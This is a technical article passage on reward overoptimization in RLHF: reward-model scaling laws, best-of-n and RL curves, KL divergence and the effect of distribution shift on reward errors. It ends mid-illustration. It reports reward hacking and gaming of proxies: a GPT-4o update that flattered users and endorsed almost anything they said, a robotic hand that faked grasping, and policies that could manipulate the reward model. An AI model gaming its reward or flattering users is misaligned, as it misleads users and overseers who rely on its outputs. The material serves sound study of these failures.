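# Reward overoptimization when the reward model is off-distribution

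## Reward models, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

Reward overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers use a learned measure of quality to improve a language model. Up to a point, answers that score higher are also better. Past that point, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The learned measure is a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers use one because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer.

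Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and an optimization procedure then searches for responses that the reward model scores highly. The *policy* is the language model that this procedure trains or whose outputs it selects. The *reference policy* is the same model before optimization, and it has usually been fine-tuned on written demonstrations.

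The best-known measurements of how quality rises and then falls during optimization used reward models trained on responses from the same policy being optimized. This section covers how that curve changes, under best-of-n sampling and under reinforcement learning, when the prompts or responses are unlike the reward model's training data. It also covers how much limiting the policy's movement, combining several reward models or collecting new training data still protects against overoptimization.

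### From preference pairs to a score

Most reward models learn through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in textbook form. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first response:

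P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeller's choice. Suppose a labeller prefers summary A to summary B, and the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.0, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.31. Training adjusts the weights slightly to raise A's score and lower B's. If the scores moved to 2.5 and −0.5, the probability would rise to 0.95 and the loss would drop to 0.05.

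One labelling task can yield many such pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following models, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two summaries' scores. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so the scores have no natural zero and a score of 2.5 can't be interpreted by itself. OpenAI set the zero for InstructGPT by convention, shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. The loss also wouldn't change if the reward model added a different constant for every prompt, because the two responses in a pair share a prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt are therefore better grounded than comparisons across prompts.

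### Selecting responses and changing the policy

*Best-of-n sampling* does not change the policy's weights. The system draws n responses from the reference policy, scores each one, and returns the response with the highest score. The score is called the *proxy reward* because it stands in for the quality that people want. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI study that used n up to 2,048, notes that transforming the scores does not affect the procedure as long as the transformation preserves their order.

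Best-of-n sampling quickly becomes more selective as n grows. The best of 4 samples is in the top 1% of the reference policy's responses by proxy reward about 4% of the time, the best of 64 about 47% of the time, and the best of 1,000 almost always. The outcome therefore depends more and more on the reward model's accuracy on these top responses, and less on its accuracy on ordinary ones.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. The next batch of responses comes from the updated policy. The usual objective is to maximize

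E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is an average over training prompts and over responses drawn from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference policy. The second term is the *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the reference policy, and β sets the price.

Most of the experiments use one of three algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the expected reward and makes responses more likely when their reward exceeds the prediction. It also clips its updates to remove the incentive for large changes in probabilities in a single step. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others, so it needs no second network. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also compares rewards within a group of responses, but it divides the differences by the standard deviation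 of the group's rewards and keeps PPO's clipping.

RLOO and GRPO both subtract an average reward taken over responses to the same prompt, so an error that affects every response to a prompt equally cancels out. Such an error doesn't change which response best-of-n selects either. An error that differs between responses to the same prompt can lead all three methods to favour worse responses.

The KL penalty is less common than it was. Lambert reports that many developers who adapted RLHF code to train reasoning models, whose answers a program can often check, have switched the penalty off.

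### KL divergence

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the reference policy. Draw a response from the optimized policy, divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and take the logarithm. The average over many draws is the KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π.

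With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. A response that has become 148 times as likely contributes 5 nats, and with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers its reward by 0.5. The divergence is large when the policy often writes things that the reference policy would almost never write, but small when the policy merely stops writing some of the things it used to write. Many plots put d, the square root of the KL divergence, on the horizontal axis.

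A *KL budget* is a limit on this divergence. Developers can impose one through the KL penalty, by stopping training early, or by choosing n in best-of-n sampling. A budget's limitations arise because it restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

For best-of-n, researchers commonly calculate the divergence from n alone, as log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is in general an upper bound, which the literature had wrongly treated as an equality. In their counterexample, a policy has only two possible responses, each with probability one half, and the reward model prefers one of them. The divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when best-of-n returns the preferred response every time, but the formula keeps growing with n.

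| n | log n − (n−1)/n, in nats | Square root of the formula (d) | Exact KL with two equally likely responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.69 |

The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to contain duplicates. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. Free-form answers of a paragraph or more often meet that condition, but one-word answers do not. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to other measures of divergence.

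PPO and best-of-n policies can diverge equally from the reference policy without being equally optimized. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that when PPO and best-of-n summarization policies had the same average proxy reward, human labellers judged them to be similar in quality, but the PPO policies had moved farther from the reference policy.

### A gold reward in place of human judges

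Observing overoptimization requires comparing the proxy reward with a true score at every stage of optimization. Human judges could provide the true score, but the effects are small and a curve needs many points, so the labels would be expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces the human judges with a large reward model. This model's score, called the *gold reward*, counts as true quality in the experiment.

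Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT work. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses written by the policy, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as the winner. They set aside a tenth of the labels for validation and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized the policy against a proxy model alone and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

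Since neither score has a natural zero, they shifted each one so that the initial policy's average score was 0, scaled the gold rewards to unit variance and recalibrated the proxy models. The *proxy-gold gap* is the difference between the two rewards on such a common scale. *Overoptimization* is the regime in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward stalls or falls. The resulting curves and the formulas fitted to them are the baseline for what follows.

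The method is less realistic than using human labellers. The gold model labels every pair with perfect consistency, whereas the labellers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The proxy and gold models may also share errors, because both are language models with similar training. If both score long answers too highly, the extra length will look like a real improvement in the experiment.

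Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that human labels can differ from human intent, and an experiment that treats the labels as truth cannot measure the difference. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball. Labellers may also misread what the author of a prompt wanted.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said. Lambert recounts in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that this signal overpowered the main rewards, and that users in comparison tests preferred the new version. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. A gold model fitted to the same ratings would probably have shown nothing wrong.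 Gold-reward experiments are therefore best read as measuring only the part of the problem that comes from learning a known standard imperfectly.

### Three sources of mismatch

Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on held-out examples of its own task, whereas an overoptimized policy does improve on the proxy reward, and the problem is what the proxy measures. The distinction is less clear when the reward model is *off-distribution*, meaning that it scores prompts or responses unlike those it was trained on. Its errors on them are ordinary failures of generalization, but a validation set drawn from the training distribution cannot reveal them.

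Unfamiliar prompts are one source of mismatch. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a public reward model trained to judge English summaries and translated the source texts into French, Spanish and German. When the summaries stayed in English, the reward model ranked 70.3% of pairs correctly, down from 72.3% with the original texts.

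Mismatch can also come from responses written by a different model. Developers can use a public reward model instead of training their own, as Razin, Wang and colleagues point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), and it may have learned from the answers of quite different language models. Unfamiliar responses seem to do more harm than unfamiliar prompts. When LeVine and colleagues translated the summaries but left the source texts in English, the reward model's accuracy fell to 65.7%. Translating a response only roughly approximates having a different model write it, and the result comes from one reward model on one task.

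*Initial shift* is a mismatch that exists before optimization begins, for example because the prompts are unfamiliar or the responses come from a different model. *Policy drift* is the further mismatch that optimization creates as the policy's responses change. In *Llama 2* (2023), the report on its chat models, Meta warns that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on an improved policy's outputs. Meta collected human preferences in weekly batches and gathered new ones on the latest model's responses before each new round of tuning.

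Reinforcement learning compounds drift because each step samples from the policy that the previous step produced. Best-of-n sampling selects unusual responses, but it draws all its candidates from the reference policy, however large n is.

A policy can drift away from the reward model's training distribution without overoptimizing the reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge calibrated so that its score matches the probability that an answer is correct. Over 100 steps of reinforcement learning on a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The run was short and used questions with an answer key, so it shows only that drift without overoptimization is possible.

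The researchers could tell because they checked the reward on the policy's own answers, whereas standard benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed collection of responses, usually from other models. Reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the current policy's responses, so benchmark accuracy can mislead, as Razin and colleagues warn. A more relevant measure is *on-policy accuracy*, the share of pairs of the current policy's responses that the reward model ranks in the same order as the gold reward. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also advises researchers to test a trained policy by some measure other than the reward model used to train it.

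Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give an upper bound on the reward model's error under distribution mismatch. The error in average reward under the current policy is at most the model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution multiplied by two coefficients, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. Each coefficient equals 1 when nothing has changed. With a training error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a prompt coefficient of 1.5 and a response coefficient of 2, the average reward could be wrong by as much as 0.3.

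This is an upper bound, and the actual error may be far smaller. But the coefficients multiply, so a shift in prompts increases the error that a given change in responses could cause. The response coefficient compares the current policy with the policies that generated the responses in the reward model's training data. If the reward model was trained on another model's answers, this coefficient can be well above 1 before optimization begins.

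## The curves measured with a reward model that starts on-distribution

Gao and colleagues trained their proxy models on pairs of responses that the policy had written before optimization. The prompts were of the same kind that they later used to optimize the policy, so the proxies started on-distribution. Both coefficients in the bound by Tang, Chen and He would therefore begin at 1, and any later mismatch would come from the optimization itself. The runs are four years old and used GPT-3 models, but researchers still compare new measurements with them.

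### The experiment

Most runs used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy that the researchers had fine-tuned on the InstructGPT labellers' demonstrations. For best-of-n sampling, they used values of n up to 60,000. They estimated the result for each smaller n by averaging over all subsets of that size, which gives much smoother curves than drawing new responses for each n. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO and set the KL penalty to zero, because a penalty had widened the proxy-gold gap in a separate test.

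One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. The gold reward is this erratic on single prompts, and it rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts.

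### Formulas for the two curves

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the average gold reward R for each method, with d the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Both α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient in the training objective. Broadly, α describes how fast gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the curve bends back down.

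The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all of the data, so it has weaker support. It also can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix the slope, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

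Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the distance at the peak, as the maximum gold reward.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that point α − β log d equals β, so the gold reward is βd.

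| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | βd |
| Share of the peak gain left at twice that distance | 0% | 61% |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 2 times the peak distance | 2.72 times the peak distance |

The paper shows its fitted coefficients only in graphs, so the numbers in the following examples are invented. For best-of-n with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = 2 (4 nats, or n of about 147), where it is 0.8 standard deviations above the reference policy's average. By n = 22,000 the gain has fallen to 0.6, the same as at n = 6.

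With α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, a KL divergence of 55 nats, where the gold reward is 1.11. This curve is flatter around its peak than the best-of-n curve, so overshooting reduces the gold reward less. But the location of the peak is hard to predict because it depends exponentially on α/β. If β were 10% lower, the KL divergence at the peak would almost double, to 106 nats. The same change would move the best-of-n peak only from 4 to 4.9 nats.

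The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It grows roughly in proportion to d at large distances, but a straight line fits poorly, and their fits underestimated it when extrapolated. They therefore have a law for gold reward but not for the gap between proxy and gold reward.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the general pattern with open models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. Their proxies also trained on the policy's own responses. Under PPO, gold reward rose and then fell. Under best-of-n, the fall was hard to see, even with n up to 12,500, until they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training pairs. So with an on-distribution proxy trained on clean labels, n can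 be large without a clear fall in gold reward. They did not refit the two formulas, so their results replicate the general shape of the curves but not the coefficients.

### Larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models overoptimize less. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, each doubling of the proxy's parameter count lowered β by roughly the same amount, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The best-of-n α also changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all the reward models, so the benefit of size came entirely from the lower β. In the example above, lowering β by 10% at constant α raises the peak gold reward from 1.11 to 1.39.

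Later work also finds that larger reward models help, but by varying amounts. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports only modest gains in policy training from larger reward models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports larger gains. It used judges that read two stories and write a verdict on which is better, and a 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold ratings. Among judges that answered directly, the largest, at 14 billion parameters, produced the best 4-billion-parameter policy. Among judges that reasoned before answering, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

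More training data also helped in the original experiments, but the coefficients followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size hardly beat guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons did not make up for having too few. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

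Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing scaling law for data. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses from one reference policy, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then measured the highest gold reward each proxy reached with n up to 8,192. This peak grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fit to √log M was clearly better than the fit to log M only for the larger proxies.

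√log M grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%.

Their theory treats optimization as choosing among responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n such responses is about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1. The gain therefore grows roughly in proportion to d, which accounts for the rising part of the curves. The comparisons impose a similar limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a developer who knows nothing about any others can't do better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt. Together, the two limits give

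gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. Past the point where the two terms are equal, more optimization can't raise the maximum possible gain.

Aouad and colleagues found the same growth when they reweighted the reference policy's responses as ideal KL-penalized reinforcement learning would. But they did not train a policy, so the proxies never scored responses from a policy that had drifted.

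Validation loss is the obvious way to predict how robust a reward model will be before optimizing against it. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Coste and colleagues found a counterexample among five reward models that differed only in their random seed. Best-of-n did not overoptimize the one with the highest validation loss, but it did overoptimize others with lower losses. The differences in loss were minor, so validation loss may still separate good reward models from bad ones.

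### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable policy finds a reward model's weaknesses sooner by optimizing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the proxy-gold gap was nearly the same. A much larger proxy gave similar results. However, they tested only two policy sizes and warned that they could have missed a trend.

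Some newer results are consistent with these curves. Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies benefit less from a fixed reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs in which a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, checked answers to medical questions against a list of criteria and rewarded the policy for each criterion met. A panel of three stronger models then checked the same answers. The policies had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones scored higher with the panel. But the share of criteria newly credited by GPT-4o-mini that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate in all three.

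The story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues are harder to reconcile with independence from policy size. With a judge that reasoned before answering, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 of training and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130, while two smaller policies were still near their best when the record ended at about step 460. With a judge that answered directly, larger policies did better. However, these peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, and the larger policy may have moved farther with each step. The judges had also learned from human-written stories, so they were off-distribution before the policies began training. Independence from policy size may hold only for a reward model that starts on-distribution, but nobody has run the comparison that would test this.

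### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n compared

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold reward and before gold reward starts to fall. In best-of-n, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues found that in PPO without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The contrast may be even larger than their plots show. They measured the divergence of the PPO policies but calculated the divergence of best-of-n from n alone, using a formula that Beirami and colleagues showed is an upper bound. For prompts with short, likely answers such as "A sponge", the true divergence at n = 60,000 could be much lower.

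Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning begins with a somewhat larger proxy-gold gap, so it needs a higher proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it peaks at a higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either reward. A divergence of 10 nats is extreme for best-of-n but can come well before the peak in reinforcement learning.

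### Reading the coefficients through Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues explain the fall in gold reward with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They link α to one type of Goodhart effect in a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and β to another.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed around zero. Among responses with proxy reward x, the average gold reward is then

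x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, a response with a proxy reward of 3 has an average gold reward of 2, and the remaining 1 is noise. A higher proxy reward still means a higher gold reward on average, so this kind of noise makes the curve less steep but never turns it downward. The researchers therefore attribute the gap between α and the proxy reward's steeper slope to noise.

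*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumption to relate a reward model's pairwise accuracy to the share of the predicted gain that is real. With normal distributions, half of the gain in proxy reward is real at 75% accuracy, and about a fifth is real at 65%. If noise were the only problem, a developer could scale down the proxy reward by a constant factor and optimize without limit.

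*Extremal* Goodhart is failure outside the training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy may then write answers far longer than any in those pairs. Gao and colleagues expect such failures to cause most of the fall in gold reward, and so to account for most of β. The drop in β for larger reward models would then reflect better generalization. They also expect new training data to counteract the β term but not the losses from noise.

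The other two types play a smaller part. In *causal* Goodhart, the reward model relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, which would look much like noise in these curves. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the formulas might fail for stronger ones. That caveat is more serious for current models than it was for GPT-3.

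All of this is an interpretation of the curves, because no run varied the noise while keeping the distribution fixed, or the reverse. The extremal reading is also less natural for best-of-n, where every candidate comes from the distribution the proxy was trained on. Responses there can be "outside the training distribution" only in the sense that they are so rare that the training pairs contain almost none like them.

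Noise alone can make average true quality fall if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) considered heavy-tailed errors that are independent of true quality. An extreme proxy reward then almost always comes from an extreme error. As selection becomes stricter, average quality can rise at first, but it eventually falls back to where it started. With light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, it keeps rising.

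The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. One with 7 billion parameters gave scores close to a normal distribution on 16,000 responses from a chat model. This favours the extremal reading, although they tested only two models and measured the spread of the rewards, not the errors. Independent errors also can't explain why a policy ends up worse than it began. When selection depends only on proxy reward, a better response is always at least as likely to be chosen as a worse one with the same error, so average quality can't drop below its starting value.

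A shortage of data doesn't have to cause a fall in gold reward either. The proof by Aouad and colleagues uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. If the comparisons provide no information about a response, it gets an average score. The average proxy reward equals the average gold reward under every policy that relies on those comparisons, so optimizing the proxy further never lowers the average gold reward. Real reward models cause trouble because they give unfamiliar responses high scores that the data don't support.

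### Direct alignment methods

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities act as an implicit reward, which is high for responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference policy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train policies with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries from the dataset, and win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Policies with a loose KL budget often did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

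The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these data support a curve that rises and then falls but can't show which formula is right. *RePO* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits a method with no reference policy when d is replaced by the average difference in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses.

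In the DPO experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the smallest policy began to overoptimize almost immediately, and the largest was much less prone to it. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model as well. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that policy size hardly matters.

The cause may be different than in reinforcement learning, because these methods never use a reward model to score new responses. Rafailov and colleagues point to the training loss, which constrains the probabilities of responses in the dataset but leaves those of other responses largely unconstrained. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, with one labeller preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. The loss is at its minimum when the policy divides its probability equally between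 those two, but it is just as low when the policy puts nearly all of its probability on the third response, which neither labeller saw.

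## How distribution shift changes reward errors and the shape of the curve

To measure the errors that initial shift causes, researchers can give the reward model a fixed set of response pairs and count how many it ranks correctly. This test takes little compute. It produces no curve, because nothing is optimized against the reward model, but it gives some indication of how steeply the curve will rise at first.

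### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

In an early test of this kind, LeVine and colleagues translated both the source texts and the summaries, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 64.4%, a loss of 7.9 percentage points. Translating only the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, so most of the loss came from the unfamiliar responses.

Their reward model was small, and machine translation adds its own errors. In a second test, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced random words. Noise in the responses again did more harm than noise in the prompts, although they don't claim that such noise resembles any real shift. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. The reward model may have scored the summaries largely without using the source text, in which case its robustness to unfamiliar prompts would be the result of a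 flaw.

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the same four-way comparison with more realistic shifts. They trained reward models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 51,200 response pairs written by 17 language models, ranging from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. ArmoRM, a public reward model, supplied the gold reward. The test sets contained new prompts, responses from four new language models, or both. For these sets they report Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that converts to pairwise accuracy as (1 + τ)/2 when there are no ties.

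| Prompts | Responses | LeVine and colleagues | Hong and colleagues, Llama 1B | Hong and colleagues, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 72.3% | 81.3% | 85.0% |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | 70.3% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | 65.7% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | 64.4% | 75.3% | 79.4% |

The newer results confirm the pattern, with a loss of 5 to 6 points on unfamiliar responses and almost none on unfamiliar prompts. The levels can't be compared across the two experiments because human labels are noisier than a gold model's.

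The newer experiment probably understates the effect of shifting the prompts and may overstate the effect of shifting the responses. The new prompts came from the same dataset as the old ones, so that shift was mild. The four new language models were all small, so their responses were probably closer in quality than those of the original 17, and responses of similar quality are hard to rank even for a reward model trained on responses in the same style.

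A reward model can still be useful after larger changes in prompts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes experiments with process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. When models trained on easy problems were used on harder ones, weighting the votes among sampled answers by their scores beat a simple majority vote by 8 to 10%.

The damage from a given shift also depends on how the reward model computes its score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary reward models with the implicit reward of DPO, using the same data and the same six starting models. The implicit rewards were less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. An ordinary reward model scores a response through the network's internal representation,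 which is similar for two sentences with the same meaning. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the exact words, so training that raises the reward of one sentence can leave the reward of its paraphrase unchanged or lower it.

### Confidence

A reward model's confidence in ranking a pair of responses is the probability it assigns to the higher-scoring one. LeVine and colleagues grouped pairs by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of pairs the model ranked correctly. The average difference, called the calibration error, was 14.5% on the original English texts, 10.8% with translated prompts and 20.0% with translated summaries.

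If all of this error is overconfidence, average confidence is accuracy plus the error. By this estimate, confidence was about 87% on the original texts and 86% on translated summaries, even though accuracy was almost 7 points lower on the translated summaries. Confidence seems to have fallen more on translated prompts, to 81%, although accuracy there hardly changed.

The test with random words showed the same overconfidence at low levels of noise, where accuracy fell faster than confidence. With very heavy noise, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original texts. Translation had roughly the same effect as changing 15% of the words. An optimized policy usually writes fluent text, so its responses are probably more like lightly altered text than nonsense, and the reward model would therefore be overconfident on them.

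Hong and colleagues propose that overconfidence comes from the lengths of the vectors that represent responses. The model computes a score by multiplying a response's vector by output weights whose length hardly changes in training, so the easiest way to widen the gap between two scores is to lengthen the vectors. Training also makes their lengths more varied. On unfamiliar data, the lengths differ from those seen in training, which changes the scores. A penalty that kept the sum of the scores in each training batch close to zero reduced the variation. But it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new prompts and responses only from 79.4% to 80.5%, so this mechanism can't explain most of the loss in accuracy.

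A reward model can also be miscalibrated when the text looks familiar but a different model is writing it. Process reward models estimate, at each step of a solution, the chance that the final answer will be correct. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that these estimates tend to be too high, especially on hard competition problems and when a weaker language model writes the solution. The reward model gives a promising partial solution the same estimate regardless of which model is writing it, but a weaker model is less likely to finish it correctly. Recalibration removed most of the bias.

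A judge can stay calibrated when the policy changes. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tracked the accuracy of a new policy's answers about twice as closely as a standard judge, though neither was calibrated on that policy's answers.

LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the reward model's scores, using a formula that combines the two scores in a pair. Given one ordinary and one translated example, the formula identified the translated one 73% of the time when only the summary was in another language and 63% of the time when only the source text was, compared with 50% for guessing. This modest performance is unsurprising because the formula uses the absolute level of the scores, which training on pairs leaves undetermined.

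### Shortcuts that stop working

Part of some reward models' benchmark accuracy comes from accidental regularities. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered examples from RewardBench, a popular benchmark, in 28 ways that should leave the ranking of the two responses unchanged. They tested ten of the benchmark's top reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and found that large models were about as fragile as small ones. Among the models that produce scores, the one that did best on the original examples was no longer the best in 18 of the 28 tests.

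In the original benchmark's mathematics examples, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect solution puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had evidently relied on the format as well as the mathematics.

In many of the tests, accuracy fell below 50%, so the reward model scored the worse response higher more often than not. Several of these alterations were adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program. Natural changes reduced accuracy less. On chat examples, a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves lost 15 points of accuracy across all the alterations, but only 5 points when they paraphrased the text.

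They also trained a version of the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which roughly halved the overall loss on chat examples. A language model judged answers produced by best-of-64 sampling and by fine-tuning on the selected responses. It preferred the answers obtained with this version over those obtained with the standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. This is some evidence that robustness on fixed pairs carries over to optimization, but the judge had also written the training paraphrases, so it may have favoured the reward model trained on them.

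### An illustration of how errors become a curve

A simple model shows how errors like these could change the curve. It is an illustration, not a fit to data. Suppose the proxy reward p of the reference policy's responses follows a standard normal distribution, and that responses with proxy reward p have an average gold reward of

ρp − c(p² − 1).

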